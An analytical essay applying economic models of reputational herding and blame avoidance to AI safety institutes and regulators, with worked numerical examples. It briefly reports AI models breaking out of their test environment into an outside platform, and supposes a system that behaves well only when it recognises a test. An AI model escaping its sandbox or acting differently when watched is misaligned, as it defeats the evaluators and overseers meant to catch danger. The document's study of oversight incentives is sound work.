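# Reputational herding and blame avoidance among regulators judging AI safety

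## Why official judges of AI safety might repeat one another's verdicts

Reputational herding means repeating an earlier judgment, against one's own evidence, to look competent or to share the blame if the judgment proves wrong. Economists developed the idea to explain how professional investors behave. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who care about their standing in the labour market may mimic other managers' investments and ignore good information of their own. Officials who judge the safety of AI systems also answer to people who will later decide on their jobs and budgets, so they may have the same incentive. This is hard to show, because experts agree with one another for several reasons, most of them legitimate.

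Suppose a government institute, Institute A, tests a new AI model and announces that the model's risks are acceptable. Three weeks later, Institute B, in another country, finishes its own tests, in which the model broke into a simulated company network. Institute A had reported that the model could not do this. The director of Institute B does not know whether her team has found a real danger or made a mistake in the set-up. She can publish a dissent, or she can announce that Institute B has reached the same conclusion as Institute A and leave the network result in an internal file.

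Several kinds of oversight body, meaning any organisation that judges the safety of AI systems for the public, could find themselves in her position. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Non-profit evaluators such as METR test models by agreement with the developers. These bodies can only advise, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Oversight bodies may also test a model at different times, so a later tester may already know what an earlier one concluded. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI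 models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A verdict is a body's published conclusion about safety, as distinct from its raw test results. A body can err by passing a dangerous system, which is a missed danger, or by condemning a safe one, which is a false alarm. The director of Institute B can repeat another body's verdict or dissent from it, and either choice can turn out right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

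| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Institute B repeats "acceptable" | Missed danger, in company | Right, in company |
| Institute B dissents | Right, alone | False alarm, alone |

The two errors come to light differently. A missed danger that ends in harm has a date and victims, so journalists and legislators can trace it back to the officials who might have stopped it, and they do so even before it is clear who was responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and urged the EU's AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office's enforcement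 powers took effect only in August, after the break-in.

A false alarm usually leaves no such evidence. If a regulator blocks a safe model, nobody gets to observe that it would have caused no harm, and most of the people who would have benefited from it do not know that they would have. The developer will protest, but it would probably protest a justified ban too, so outsiders learn little from the protest.

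The position is partly reversed for a body that can only advise. The developer may release the model despite the warning, and each month without a disaster then counts against the body that gave it. This is not entirely fair, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster would cause none nine times out of ten. Still, a false alarm can embarrass an advisory institute in a way that it seldom embarrasses a regulator with the power to block a release.

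Parole officials face a similar imbalance. The public hears when a released prisoner commits another crime, but cannot know which of the prisoners kept in prison would have committed none. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, note that officials who grant early parole to potentially dangerous criminals frequently rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions. An AI regulator could similarly use an earlier verdict from a respected institute to back up its own.

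The imbalance also suggests that regulators with blocking powers will copy warnings more readily than clearances. Fear of missing a danger, on its own, pushes the director of Institute B to dissent from Institute A's verdict of "acceptable". She gains from repeating that verdict only if sharing an error with Institute A reduces her blame enough to outweigh the fear. If Institute A had called the model dangerous while her own tests found nothing, both her fear of missing a danger and the prospect of shared blame would have pushed her to repeat the verdict.

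### Career concerns and blame avoidance

Two motives could lead the director to set her own tests aside. The first is what economists call career concerns, the wish to appear competent to outside observers because future jobs, budgets or powers depend on their opinion. These observers cannot see competence directly, so they infer it from what an official concluded, what other officials concluded and, sometimes, what happened afterwards. An official who understands this has a reason to choose the conclusion that will make her look competent, even if her evidence supports a different one.

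John Maynard Keynes made the best-known statement of this point in 1936, before economists modelled it. *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* explains why so few professionals invest for the long term. Where committees, boards or banks manage the funds, Keynes observed, the long-term investor attracts the most criticism, because his behaviour is bound to look eccentric and rash to average opinion. If he succeeds, people take his success as proof of his rashness, and if he fails in the short run, he can expect little mercy. Worldly wisdom, Keynes concluded, teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

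Keynes held that even being right alone does the dissenter no good. This is a stronger claim than the case of the two institutes requires, and it seems doubtful for a safety body. An institute that alone warned of a disaster would probably gain a great deal of standing. Reputational herding requires only the weaker half of his remark, that people forgive a shared error more easily than a solitary one. Keynes offered the remark as an observation about boards and bankers, and gave no data to support it.

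Political scientists study a related motive called blame avoidance. An official avoids blame when she chooses what will be easiest to defend afterwards over what she judges best. Hinterleitner and Sager define it more broadly, as everything officeholders do to protect themselves when an event threatens to bring blame on them. They build on the political scientist Kent Weaver, who argued in 1986 that avoiding blame comes before an official's other aims, because those who fail at it are likely to lose their posts and the chance to pursue anything else. Officials respond to the threat they perceive, which may be larger or smaller than the real one.

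Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish blame avoidance after a scandal from the precautions that officials take beforehand. Copying a verdict would be a precaution, as would what Weaver called "circling the wagons", which means spreading responsibility over as many policymakers as possible so that less blame falls on any one of them. But the director of Institute B could take other precautions, such as handing the question to an outside commission, delaying publication, or basing the verdict on a fixed scoring rule. Evidence of blame avoidance is therefore only weak evidence of copying, because blame avoidance can be common in an agency that never copies anyone.

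### Four explanations of agreement

If Institute B announces that the model's risks are acceptable, an outsider who sees two matching verdicts and doesn't know about the internal file could explain them in four ways.

The simplest explanation is common evidence. Both institutes may have run the same benchmark, relied on the same documents from the developer, or hired people with the same training, and they would then agree even if neither had heard of the other. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a survey of financial research, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) call this "spurious herding" and distinguish it from deliberate imitation. Agreement points to common evidence if it persists when the bodies work at the same time without knowing each other's conclusions, or if it weakens once they use different methods. A benchmark that fails to detect a dangerous ability will fail in every laboratory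 that uses it, so Bikhchandani and Sharma's view that spurious herding is efficient, because everyone is responding sensibly to the same facts, is too optimistic for safety testing.

In informational herding, a regulator really does copy an earlier verdict, and it has a good reason to, because that verdict is evidence about the truth. Suppose that before any tests the model was as likely to be safe as dangerous, that Institute A's tests give the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and that Institute B's do so 70 per cent of the time. Institute A finds the model safe and Institute B finds it dangerous. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule puts the odds of safety at 0.8/0.2 times 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63 per cent. If Institute B's director wanted only to be right, she would side with Institute A against her own team, though 63 per cent might not be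 enough for her to pass the model if she thought a missed danger much worse than a false alarm. Two signs of this motive are that the follower defers more to bodies with better access or a better record, and that it still defers when nobody will ever know what it concluded.

The director's private signal is what her own tests and expertise indicate before she looks at anyone else's verdict. In reputational herding, that signal still persuades her after she takes Institute A's verdict into account, but she repeats A's verdict because of how dissent would look. The most direct sign of this is a gap between the public verdict and what the same people wrote or said in private. Another is that officials copy less when verdicts become anonymous and more when an audience is watching. Neither sign is perfect, since anonymity would also make dissent easier for an official who simply dislikes standing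 out, and Bikhchandani and Sharma list such a taste for conformity as a separate reason for imitation.

Reputational herding is distinct from informational herding, not an extreme form of it. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the 1990 article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) compared the two and showed that either can occur without the other. They added that a concern for reputation may sometimes improve the flow of information, since it can lead an official to reveal a signal that someone interested only in the outcome would have ignored.

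The remaining explanation is direct political or legal pressure. A minister may demand a particular verdict, or a law may oblige one body to accept another's certificate. This pressure can look like a career concern because the official fears for her job in both cases. But career concerns arise when observers want to find out who is competent, whereas a minister who applies pressure wants a particular verdict whether or not it is true. Evidence of this pressure would include an instruction or a legal duty, verdicts that change with the government while the test results stay the same, and compliance even where no other body has yet given a verdict to copy.

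Pressure can also silence regulators instead of making them agree. The Trump administration reportedly ordered the US testing body to stop publishing its reports on leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Later that year CAISSI staff began reporting informally to the White House, and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described critics' fears that the centre's findings could be altered or muted. An American finding could disappear in this way even if no regulator was worried about its reputation.

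These motives can operate together, and a list of matching verdicts will rarely separate them. Bikhchandani and Sharma reached that conclusion about financial markets, where researchers have thousands of trades to study. An analyst can try to subtract everyone's reaction to public news, but if the decisions still cluster, the cause could be informational motives, reputational motives or the way managers are paid. Without data on what the participants privately expected, the analyst can do little more to distinguish these explanations. A sudden collapse of consensus fits both kinds of herding, because both rest on little information and so break up easily when new facts arrive. More useful evidence comes from records of private opinion, or from a change in who can see a verdict while the facts stay the same.

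### What copying costs when the verdict is right

Even if Institute A was right about the model, Institute B's announcement misleads the public about the evidence. Because Institute B didn't publish its own result, people count two independent tests in the model's favour when there was one for and one against.

The loss grows with the number of institutes, even if they all copy in good faith. Bikhchandani and Sharma give an example with investors that also applies readily to institutes. The institutes decide in turn, and each has a private signal of equal quality and sees its predecessors' decisions but not their signals. The first follows its own signal. The second does the same if its signal agrees with the first decision, and otherwise tosses a coin because the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two decisions match, the third should repeat them even if its own signal disagrees,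 because together they outweigh one contrary signal. The fourth knows this, so it learns nothing from the third's decision and is in the same position. From then on, the decisions reveal nothing about private signals, however many more institutes join in.

Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that such a sequence settles on the wrong answer 43.4 per cent of the time when each signal is right only 55 per cent of the time. A single judge would be wrong 45 per cent of the time, so a long line of concurring verdicts is hardly more reliable than one. If a hundred such judges had pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 16 per cent of the time. The sequence does worse because later judges see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. If Institute B had published its network test with its verdict, a third institute could have weighed the result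 for itself, even if the director had still sided with Institute A.

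## The two-manager model applied to two safety institutes

Scharfstein and Stein described two managers who decide, one after the other, whether to make the same investment. Their model fits the two institutes if investing stands for announcing that an AI system is safe and declining stands for announcing that it is dangerous. The model then gives the expected reputation of Institute B's director if she dissents from Institute A's verdict and if she repeats it.

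### The sequence and the assumptions

The system is either safe or dangerous, and at first nobody knows which. Institute A tests it, receives a private signal and announces a verdict. Institute B, which has read A's verdict but not A's results, then runs its own tests and announces a verdict. When the truth comes out, an audience of ministers, legislators and possible employers compares it with both verdicts and revises its opinion of each institute. In the model, the two directors care only about this final opinion.

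The audience wants to know whether each institute is able. An able institute's tests give some information about the system, while a less able institute's tests give only noise. Neither institute knows which kind it is.

The model's distinctive assumption is that two able institutes always receive the same signal. Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides on the model, that smart agents "observe a piece of the same truth". Able institutes can still be wrong, because even they cannot predict some things, and when one is wrong, so is the other. For example, an AI system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test might fool every competent institute at once. If at least one of the two institutes is less able, an error by one is no evidence of whether the other has erred.

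Five quantities describe the situation. The values in the last column are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Symbol | Meaning for the institutes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Probability, before any tests, that the system is safe | 0.5 |
| θ | Probability, before any verdicts, that an institute is able | 0.5 |
| p | Probability that an able institute's signal is "safe" when the system is safe | 0.8 |
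| q | Probability that an able institute's signal is "safe" when the system is dangerous | 0.2 |
| z | Probability that a less able institute's signal is "safe", whatever the system is like | 0.5 |

An able institute is therefore right 80 per cent of the time, and a less able one 50 per cent. The two kinds are equally common, so an institute of unknown ability has a 65 per cent chance of being right.

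### What each verdict does to Institute B's reputation

Institute A has announced that the system is safe, but Institute B's tests indicate that it is dangerous. Suppose for now that the audience expects B to report its own result honestly. B's reputation is the audience's probability that B is able, and it starts at 0.5.

If B dissents and the system turns out to be dangerous, the audience can rule out that both institutes are able, because they would then have received the same signal. If only A is able, the probability of these two signals is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, because able institutes are wrong 20 per cent of the time and B's noise had a 50 per cent chance of pointing to danger. If only B is able, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and if neither is able, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. All four combinations of ability were equally likely at the start, so B's reputation, the probability that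 it is able, becomes 0.40/(0.10 + 0.40 + 0.25), or 0.53.

The same steps give B's reputation in the other three outcomes.

| | Right alone | Wrong alone | Right together | Wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both able | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Only A able | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Only B able | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Neither able | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
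| B's reputation | 0.40/0.75 = 0.53 | 0.10/0.75 = 0.13 | 1.20/1.85 = 0.65 | 0.30/0.65 = 0.46 |

A's verdict contradicts the director's own tests, and the two are equally reliable, so she thinks the system is as likely to be safe as dangerous. If she dissents, her institute's reputation will average 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.33. If she repeats A's verdict, the audience will think her tests agreed with A's, and the average will be much higher, at 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.56.

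The director copies mainly because she fears raising a false alarm alone. The advantage of copying comes entirely from the possibility that the system is safe, in which case dissent would leave her institute at 0.13 instead of 0.65. If the system is dangerous, she would have done better to dissent. Sharing the mistake reduces the penalty for missing a danger, but being wrong together still leaves her institute at 0.46, compared with 0.53 for being right alone.

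The figure for being right alone is the least convincing of the four. It is barely above the 0.5 that B started with, which comes close to Keynes's stronger claim that even success does a dissenter no good. In the model, disagreement proves to the audience that at least one institute is not able, so the audience still partly suspects B even after events show that B was right. After a real disaster, people would hardly reason that an able institute should have made the same mistake as everyone else.

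The model also leaves out any wish to prevent harm. Suppose the director has this wish too. On a scale where 1 is the value to her of going from certainly incompetent to certainly competent in the audience's eyes, copying is worth 0.22 more to her reputation than dissent. Since she thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, she would still dissent if she minded a missed danger at least 0.44 more than a false alarm. Many people who choose to work in AI safety may well have a preference that strong.

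### Why honest reporting cannot last

B's director will announce "safe" whatever B's tests indicate, so the audience would be wrong to expect B to be honest, as it has done so far. If the tests indicate safety, she has two signals in favour and expects a reputation of 0.60 from agreeing and 0.24 from dissenting.

An audience that understands this learns nothing about B from its agreement with A, so B's reputation stays at 0.5 whether or not the system turns out to be safe. If B's director dissented and the audience took it as a sign that her tests had found danger, her reputation would again average 0.33, so she keeps copying. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing course alone.

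Institute A behaves differently because it has nobody to copy. When its tests indicate safety, it is 65 per cent sure that the system is safe, and announcing "safe" gives it the best chance of being right. Its reputation averages 0.50 if it announces "safe" and 0.40 if it announces "unsafe", so it reports honestly.

Copying does not raise Institute B's reputation on average. After A has announced "safe", B's tests will agree with A's five times in eight. If B committed to reporting its results honestly before running the tests, its reputation would average 0.60 when the results agreed and 0.33 when they didn't, or 0.5 overall, the same as it gets by copying. But once B's director has seen a result that contradicts A's, she is better off hiding it, and the audience knows this. Committing in advance to publish the raw results would therefore not lower her institute's reputation on average,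 and the public would get the benefit of a second test.

The mathematics shows only that B's verdict stops carrying information. Moreno de Barreda points out that B could just as well contradict A every time, whatever its tests found, and an audience that expected this would learn equally little. The model predicts agreement because Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that an uninformative manager makes whichever choice looks better given the first manager's decision. That assumption seems reasonable for an institute, which would find it hard to explain why it always contradicted A.

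### What the public loses

If both institutes reported honestly and both announced "safe", the public could reasonably be 74 per cent confident that the system was safe, since the sums in the table give 1.85/(1.85 + 0.65) = 0.74. If B copies A, the second verdict adds no information, and confidence should stay at the 65 per cent that A's verdict alone supports.

People who don't realise that B is copying will be too confident in the system, at 74 per cent. Those who do realise it will stop at 65 per cent, which is the right figure given what they know, but they still miss out on the result in B's files. In three cases out of eight, that result would have lowered their confidence to 50 per cent, and in the other five it would have raised it to 74. Nobody outside B can tell which result it found, so a government that would allow a system's release at 74 per cent but not at 50 has to make the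 same decision in both cases.

### If able institutes did not share a signal

To see how much this depends on able institutes receiving the same signal, suppose instead that their errors are independent, like everyone else's. The audience can then judge B by whether it was right and ignore what A announced. An institute that was right gets a reputation of 0.40/0.65 = 0.62, and one that was wrong gets 0.10/0.35 = 0.29. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the director expects a reputation of 0.45 from either dissent or agreement.

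| | Right alone | Wrong alone | Right together | Wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able institutes share a signal | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| All signals independent | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

A shared signal helps an institute most when both institutes are wrong, raising its reputation from 0.29 to 0.46. The audience reasons that the same thing could easily have misled two able institutes. In *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of research on expert advice, Valsecchi identifies this "sharing-the-blame" effect as the source of herding in the model. The same reasoning lowers the reputation of an institute that dissents, whether it proves right or wrong.

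Scharfstein and Stein took the tie at 0.45 to mean that reputational herding occurs only when able managers' errors are correlated. If so, regulators who used truly independent methods would have no reputational reason to copy one another.

### Ottaviani and Sørensen's correction

That conclusion was too strong. Ottaviani and Sørensen traced the tie to a condition that the original article imposed, z = αp + (1 − α)q. This condition requires able and less able judges to receive a "safe" signal equally often, so that a judge's own signal gives no information about its ability. The example satisfies it, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, but with the other values unchanged, it holds only if the system was exactly as likely to be safe as dangerous before testing.

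Suppose people had initially thought the system 60 per cent likely to be safe, perhaps because earlier versions had caused no trouble. Signals are independent, A has announced "safe" and B's tests indicate danger. The two signals cancel out, so B's director still thinks the system 60 per cent likely to be safe. If she announces "safe", her reputation will average 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.48. If she announces "dangerous", it will average 0.6 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.42. She therefore repeats A's verdict, even though able institutes do not share a signal and there is no blame to spread.

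With independent signals, B suppresses its own result only when A's verdict matches what people already expected. If A had announced "dangerous" and B's tests had indicated safety, the director would again have put the probability of safety at 60 per cent, but dissenting would have improved her prospects. If opinion is lopsided enough, even A announces what everyone already believes. In the example, A reports honestly only if the initial probability of safety is between 35 and 65 per cent.

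Scharfstein and Stein's condition is also hard to maintain when several institutes judge a system in turn. Even if it holds for the first institute, that institute's verdict shifts opinion about the system, so the condition can no longer hold for the second. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if signals are independent and the line of judges is long enough, reputational herding is certain to occur, whatever people believed at the start. They also show that if tests can come back inconclusive, but not too often, the second judge may herd even when the special condition holds.

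The correction makes reputational herding more widespread in theory, but also harder to recognise. At 60 per cent, a director who cared only about the truth and thought the two errors equally bad would also announce "safe". Ottaviani and Sørensen note that with simple independent signals like these, concern for reputation and concern for the truth can produce identical behaviour.

The right decision and the one that protects a director's reputation can differ when one error is worse than the other. A director who thinks a missed danger is twice as harmful as a false alarm should pass the system only if it is more than 67 per cent likely to be safe. At 60 per cent she should reject it, but concern for her reputation would still lead her to repeat A's decision to pass it.

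The correlation between the two institutes' errors is another way to separate the motives. If it is high, B learns little from A's verdict that it hasn't learned from its own tests, so it has less reason to defer to that verdict as evidence. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, however, correlated errors among able managers make copying more attractive. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, uses this contrast to distinguish the two kinds of herding.

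### The order of testing

The model requires that the institutes judge in a fixed order and that the second sees the first one's verdict. For a few weeks in 2026, the White House tried to impose the first condition by asking British testers to wait until the United States had reviewed a model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that a senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. Under that policy, the British institute would always have been Institute B, the one whose evidence was at risk.

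In October the administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Which institute tests first now depends largely on the developers, who give the British institute access voluntarily. Even if the order were fixed, the second institute could copy the first only if it learned what the first had concluded. If American testers keep their conclusions secret, as they reportedly began to do in 2026, British testers cannot copy them unless the Americans share them privately.

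If both institutes had to announce their verdicts at the same moment, without knowing each other's, directors would report honestly, even if able directors still received the same signal. A director whose tests indicated danger would expect a reputation of 0.50 from reporting it and only 0.36 from announcing "safe", because her own result would be her best guide to what the other institute was about to announce.

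### Shared methods

AI institutes probably make correlated errors, since they can use the same benchmarks and the same documents from developers. But the model applies only if the able institutes err together and the less able ones err separately.

For AI testing, the opposite pattern is at least as plausible. Weak institutes may run the same public benchmark, while strong ones design their own tests. The result in the worked example reverses if two less able institutes always receive the same noise and able ones make independent errors. When B's tests contradict A's, B now ends up with an average reputation of 0.62 if it dissents and 0.36 if it agrees, because the audience would suspect that two institutes with matching verdicts had run the same poor test.

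The director would then do better to dissent even if her tests agreed with A's. Whether sharing methods encourages copying therefore depends on whether the audience associates those methods with good institutes or bad ones. For example, an official benchmark that every respected body uses could make dissent look incompetent even if the benchmark is poor.

### Knowledge of one's own ability

An institute probably knows more about its own ability than the model assumes. Its staff know how many test runs crashed, how hard they tried to draw out a system's abilities and whether they found faults that others had missed. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that such knowledge can end copying. In the worked example, an institute stops copying once it has private grounds to believe there is a more than 67 per cent chance that it is able. The threshold falls to 55 per cent if signals are independent. Some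 institutes without such grounds will then contradict their predecessor to appear able.

Public knowledge of an institute's ability works differently, because it is part of the audience's starting opinion. Bloomberg described the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan. Suppose that such public knowledge gives Institute A a reputation of 0.8, while B still starts at 0.5. If able institutes all receive the same signal, dissent would lower B's reputation to 0.17 on average, and to 0.38 even if B turned out to be right. An institute that was only protecting its reputation would therefore defer to a better-regarded body, so such deference is not enough to show informational herding.

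The example also assumes that no test result is conclusive. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a case in which some results prove that one course is right. If signals are independent, a judge with proof reports it, and the truth is eventually revealed. If able judges share a signal, a judge may suppress even proof, especially when the first judge has a high reputation and able judges are not much better than others at obtaining proof.

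That result depends on the audience seeing only the verdict. An institute that could show legislators a recording of an AI system breaking into a network would not have to worry much that dissenting would make it look incompetent. The model fits best where interpreting the evidence takes expert judgment, or where the evidence is kept secret from the public.

### Whether the truth comes out

In the model, the truth always emerges and everyone accepts it. For AI systems this is at best partly true, because missed dangers are discovered much more readily than false alarms. The difference may grow, since a US government task force announced in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, as The Straits Times reported.

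Uncertainty of this kind would not remove the incentive to copy. If the truth never came out, the audience in the worked example would have only the two verdicts to judge by, and would put B's reputation at 0.60 after an agreement and 0.33 after a dissent, a slightly wider gap than before. The audience would treat agreement between institutes as evidence of ability, and no disaster could correct that inference. Even with independent signals, B's reputation would be 0.54 after an agreement and 0.45 after a dissent, because two able institutes are both right more often and therefore agree more often. Copying would then have a small advantage, whereas the two choices were tied before.

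When a regulator can block an AI system, its verdict determines whether anyone can find out if the system is safe in use. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) model an adviser who recommends either a risky option or a safe one. The audience sees how the risky option turns out only if somebody carries it out, and otherwise the adviser's reputation does not change. If passing an AI system is the risky option, a regulator that blocks it does not risk its reputation. Concern for reputation would then favour blocking, even after another body had passed the same system.

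Scharfstein and Stein's audience would judge the regulator more harshly, lowering Institute B's reputation to 0.33 for contradicting Institute A, even though blocking the system means no one can learn which institute was right. The two models therefore differ on whether the public thinks less of experts merely for contradicting one another, which algebra cannot settle.

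## When concern for reputation produces dissent, false unity or inaction

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the second manager copies the first because he doesn't know how able he is, he decides alone, and his choice will be tested whichever option he picks. When other economists changed these assumptions, they found that concern for reputation could also lead an official to contradict her predecessor, hide a disagreement with colleagues or refuse to approve anything. An official who dissents may therefore care about her reputation as much as one who copies.

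### Dissent as a show of ability

Avery and Chevalier (1999) found in *Herding over the career* that managers with enough private knowledge of their own ability "anti-herd", exaggerating their difference from others to look competent.

Suppose Institute A has passed an AI system and everyone is now 80 per cent sure it is safe. Institute B's director knows whether her institute is able or less able, but the audience thinks the two equally likely. An able institute's tests are right 95 per cent of the time, a less able one's 60 per cent, and all errors are independent. If B's tests point to danger and B is able, the director should put the probability of safety at only 17 per cent. If B is less able, she should still put it at 73 per cent and agree with A. If both kinds of institute announced what they believed, only able ones would ever dissent, and the audience would treat any dissent as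 proof of ability, even if it proved wrong.

Less able institutes would then start to dissent too. With these numbers, a less able institute whose tests point to danger dissents about 38 per cent of the time, although it believes the system is probably safe. At that rate, mistaken dissents are common enough to make the audience suspicious of dissent, and the institute expects a reputation of 0.40 whether it dissents or agrees.

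*Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2025) describes a 2004 model by the economist Gilat Levy in which experts contradict popular opinion to show their ability. Popular opinion in Levy's model is what people believed before any expert gave a judgment, so a regulator can anti-herd in this way even if it is the first to judge.

An institute that publishes a numerical estimate can also exaggerate to varying degrees. Valsecchi describes a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which a manager who knows his own ability makes a series of investments. Observers judge him by how far each investment departs from what they expected. He overreacts to new information at first but later underreacts, because changing course would suggest that his earlier judgments were wrong.

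The reason is that able and less able experts learn at different speeds. Suppose an institute tests the same system every year and publishes an estimate of how dangerous it is. Before testing, uncertainty about the danger has a variance of 1. The error in each year's tests has a variance of 1 for an able institute and 3 for a less able one. If both report honestly, their estimates will typically change by the following amounts, given as standard deviations.

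| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able institute | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Less able institute | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

In an institute's first year, a bold estimate is a sign of ability, because an able institute has good reason to trust its tests. By the third year, an able institute has already learned most of what it can, so a large revision suggests that its earlier work was poor. A new institute would therefore be tempted to exaggerate its findings, and an established one to stand by its old verdicts, which an outsider could easily mistake for consistency.

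In 2006, Ottaviani and Sørensen found another source of exaggeration, which does not depend on experts knowing their own ability. In their forecasting contest, the most accurate forecasters split a prize. An unusual forecast is less likely to be right, but fewer winners share the prize if it is, so forecasters give their private signals too much weight. Oversight bodies seldom compete for a single prize. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a separate model that competition makes no difference if the competitors only want to be thought better than one another and their errors are independent.

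Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez describe a more destructive kind of dissent. In their model, two experts speak at the same time, and the audience thinks one is more likely to have high ability. If that expert actually has ordinary ability, she may report the opposite of her evidence to stay ahead. This makes disagreement more likely, and an audience that cannot check who was right will mostly blame the expert it already trusted less. The tactic works only if the two start with unequal reputations and the truth rarely comes out. The truth could stay hidden when an AI system is never released, but a famous institute that wrongly cleared a dangerous system would run a serious risk of exposure.

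### Panels that agree in public

Many official verdicts come from panels whose members discuss the evidence before they vote. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2007) studied such a panel, whose members care about both the decision and seeming well informed. Visser and Swank found that concern for reputation leads the panel to hide private disagreement behind a united public front, and also makes the unconventional decision more attractive.

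An example shows why. Two regulators are judging an AI system that is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and both agree that blocking it without further evidence would do more harm than good. Able regulators can always tell whether the system is dangerous, less able ones guess, and the two kinds are equally common. The public never learns whether the system was dangerous, so it can judge the regulators only by what they do.

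If the members published their separate opinions, a disagreement would prove that at least one had guessed. Each member's reputation would then fall from 0.50 to 0.33, whereas agreement would raise it to 0.60. Both members, including the one who was right, therefore gain by hiding a disagreement.

Suppose the two members reveal only their joint decision, and block the system only if both have found signs of danger. When they block it, outsiders can tell that they agreed, and each member's reputation rises to 0.60. When they pass it, they may have disagreed, and their reputations fall to 0.45. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and both think it better to pass the system, but blocking it would make them look better informed. The wish to look well informed, which can make a panel falsely unanimous, can therefore also make it too willing to depart from the conventional decision.

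The members of this panel may have weighed all their evidence together before deciding, and none of them copies an earlier verdict. The harm is that the public cannot tell a confident panel from a divided one. Visser and Swank add that members who want different things may also mislead one another during the discussion. It is less clear how deliberate united fronts are, since Renes and Visser (2018) found limited evidence in an experiment that people form them consciously.

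The motive remains when the meeting is closed to the public, because members also judge one another. *Committees as Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) extended the model to include reputation among colleagues. Able members tend to reach the same conclusion, so a member who disagrees looks less able to the others. If one answer seemed much more likely from the start, members have a reason to voice it and keep their own findings to themselves. Even the confidential minutes would then overstate how much the members agreed.

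Concern for colleagues' opinions also has a benefit, because it gives members a reason to prepare. That reason grows stronger in larger panels, where each member has more colleagues to compare assessments with. Concern for public reputation, by contrast, gives members of a large panel little reason to prepare, because each of them hardly affects the joint decision that the public judges.

A panel must also decide whether to publish individual votes. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) cites Levy's 2007 model of committee voting for the finding that opaque procedures can push members towards existing biases. Such a bias can come from the voting rule. If blocking a system takes a large majority, members will vote against blocking more often in secret than they would in public. Levy also found that secrecy can produce better decisions than openness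 if the panel has the right voting rule.

The members in these models want to look competent. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) considered members who instead fear that interested observers will blame them for an unfavourable vote. Some of this fear can improve the joint decision, even though members dislike it. Name-Correa and Yildirim therefore recommend public votes where members fear blame too little and secret votes where they fear it too much. The better choice for an AI panel would depend on who was watching. A panel that felt pressure only from developers might do better with a secret ballot.

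### Publishing verdicts and publishing results

Openness can also distort the verdict of an official who decides alone. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) argued that the public benefits from seeing the results of an expert's actions, but that revealing the actions can encourage the expert to conform.

Prat's main example can be applied to safety testing. Assume that half of all AI systems are dangerous and half of all institutes are able. An able institute recognises every dangerous system, but its tests of safe systems are no better than a coin toss. A less able institute's tests are always a coin toss. If the public expects honest verdicts, an institute's reputation will be as follows.

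| | The system proves dangerous | The system proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| The institute announced "dangerous" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The institute announced "safe" | 0 | 0.50 |

Announcing "dangerous" is never worse for the institute and sometimes much better. Every institute would therefore announce it whatever the tests found, and would be right only half the time. If the public learned only whether the institute had been right, and not what it had announced, the institute would do best to follow its tests, and would be right 62.5 per cent of the time. The public would also learn something about the institute's ability, which it cannot do when every institute gives the same answer.

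A series of institutes in this position would all condemn the system because the public expects that verdict from an able institute, though an outsider might think they were copying one another. The problem arises only if one verdict is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. If able institutes also recognised at least three-quarters of the safe systems, institutes would still give honest verdicts when those verdicts were published.

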